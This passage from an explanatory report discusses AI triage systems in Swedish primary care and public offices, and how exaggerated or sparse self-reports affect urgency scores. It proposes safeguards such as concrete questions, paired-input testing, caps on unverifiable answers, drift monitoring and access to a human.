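Banning AI help would be hard to enforce and would hurt people with a good reason to use it, such as those who struggle to describe a real problem in writing. A better response is to rely less on how well people write.

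### Who reads the output

In some systems a professional reads the result before anyone acts on it. *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care* (Larsson, Siira and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 14 professionals in Swedish clinics, probably the same people whom Steerling and colleagues interviewed. Staff could read both the software's report and the patient's own description, but they often only glanced at the report and based the consultation on the patient's words. Some did not find the urgency ratings relevant to their work.

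So an exaggerated answer that raised the score might have had little effect, but an exaggerated description would have gone straight to the person making the decision. Reading descriptions also worked badly for people who wrote little. A nurse described parents who wrote only that their child had spots or a fever, and patients who wrote in English only that they wanted to speak English. Taking their history could then take 20 minutes or more, instead of the standard 15.

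Users of a public chatbot usually have to judge its advice themselves. Among Symptomate users who answered a question after their session about what they planned to do, 11.5% of those the chat had told to call an ambulance said they would, compared with 4.9% of those who got the same advice from the questionnaire. Both figures are low, although only 31% of chat users and 6% of questionnaire users answered the question. Those who did not plan to call may have known they had overstated their symptoms, distrusted the software, or been testing it.

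### Designing around unreliable statements

Because tone can change a model's advice while the facts stay the same, the software should ask for concrete facts before it judges urgency. The answer to "How many times did you vomit today?" depends less on a person's style than the answer to "How bad is it?" Symptomate's chat partly does this, since its language model does not set the urgency level. The prepared cases suggest that the chat works about as well as the questionnaire, but Infermedica has not reported whether it makes the result less sensitive to tone. Applicants can still invent facts, and a chatbot can help them do it.

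Asking about missing information would address the most common failure in the Oxford trial, which was people leaving things out at the start. Bean and colleagues did not compare a model that asks systematic follow-up questions with one that doesn't, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The losses that Samanta and colleagues found in conversation suggest that the software should collect answers first, then judge the case from a plain summary of the facts. They used simulated patients, so a trial with real ones would have to confirm the result.

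The ChatGPT Health test and *Sense and Sensitivity* both used paired inputs, and an office could do the same with its own cases. It could take 200 old requests with known outcomes, write a plain, an alarmed and a minimising version of each, and count how often the urgency level changes. *MedDialBench* (2026) offers a design for testing false content as well as tone. Its simulated patients invent symptoms, deny findings or withhold facts, usually one behaviour at a time, so a tester can see which one misleads the model. Simulated patients are easier to deal with than people, so an office would also need to watch real applicants use the system.

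The FairFund results are a reason to limit the weight of answers that nobody can check, since one unverified sentence about treatment was worth hundreds of dollars. In a housing office, the limit would reduce what Dev could gain by exaggerating, and audits could address the remaining incentive. But it would also hurt Ana, because records or a worker's own observation could confirm only about four of her eleven points. If all her other answers together could add at most two, she could score no higher than about 6, however openly she spoke.

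In emergency medicine, software's limited ability to tell patients apart could be dangerous. Suppose 5 of every 100 people who report crushing chest pain are having a heart attack, and the software has no other information to identify them. Sending all 100 to hospital causes 95 unnecessary visits, but it is still better than sending none if missing a heart attack is more than 19 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, which most people would accept. A medical system should therefore take such reports seriously and leave the checking to staff, who can examine the patient.

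An office should also watch for answers drifting towards the top category once applicants learn the rules. It could track answers that records can confirm separately from those they can't. If yes answers to the unverifiable questions rose from 20% to 35% while yes answers to the others stayed level, applicants might have learned what to say, or they might have come to trust the office more, as Los Angeles hopes they will. Scores that bunch just above a cut-off would point to exaggeration, as the excess of people claiming to be 65 did at the Californian flu clinic. None of these studies followed an AI triage system long enough to test whether such monitoring works.

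Patients also need a way to reach a person as well as the software. Staff at the Swedish clinics said in interviews that people with weaker writing skills, less digital experience or another first language were at a disadvantage, and that some of them went without an appointment. Nobody compared clinics with and without such an option. Asking these patients to write more would probably not help, but a telephone line would at least let someone ask them questions. Staff who deal with patients this way need to know how to act on what patients tell them. One psychologist at the Swedish clinics saw that a patient had answered yes to a question about suicidal thoughts, did not know the procedure, and had to phone a manager.
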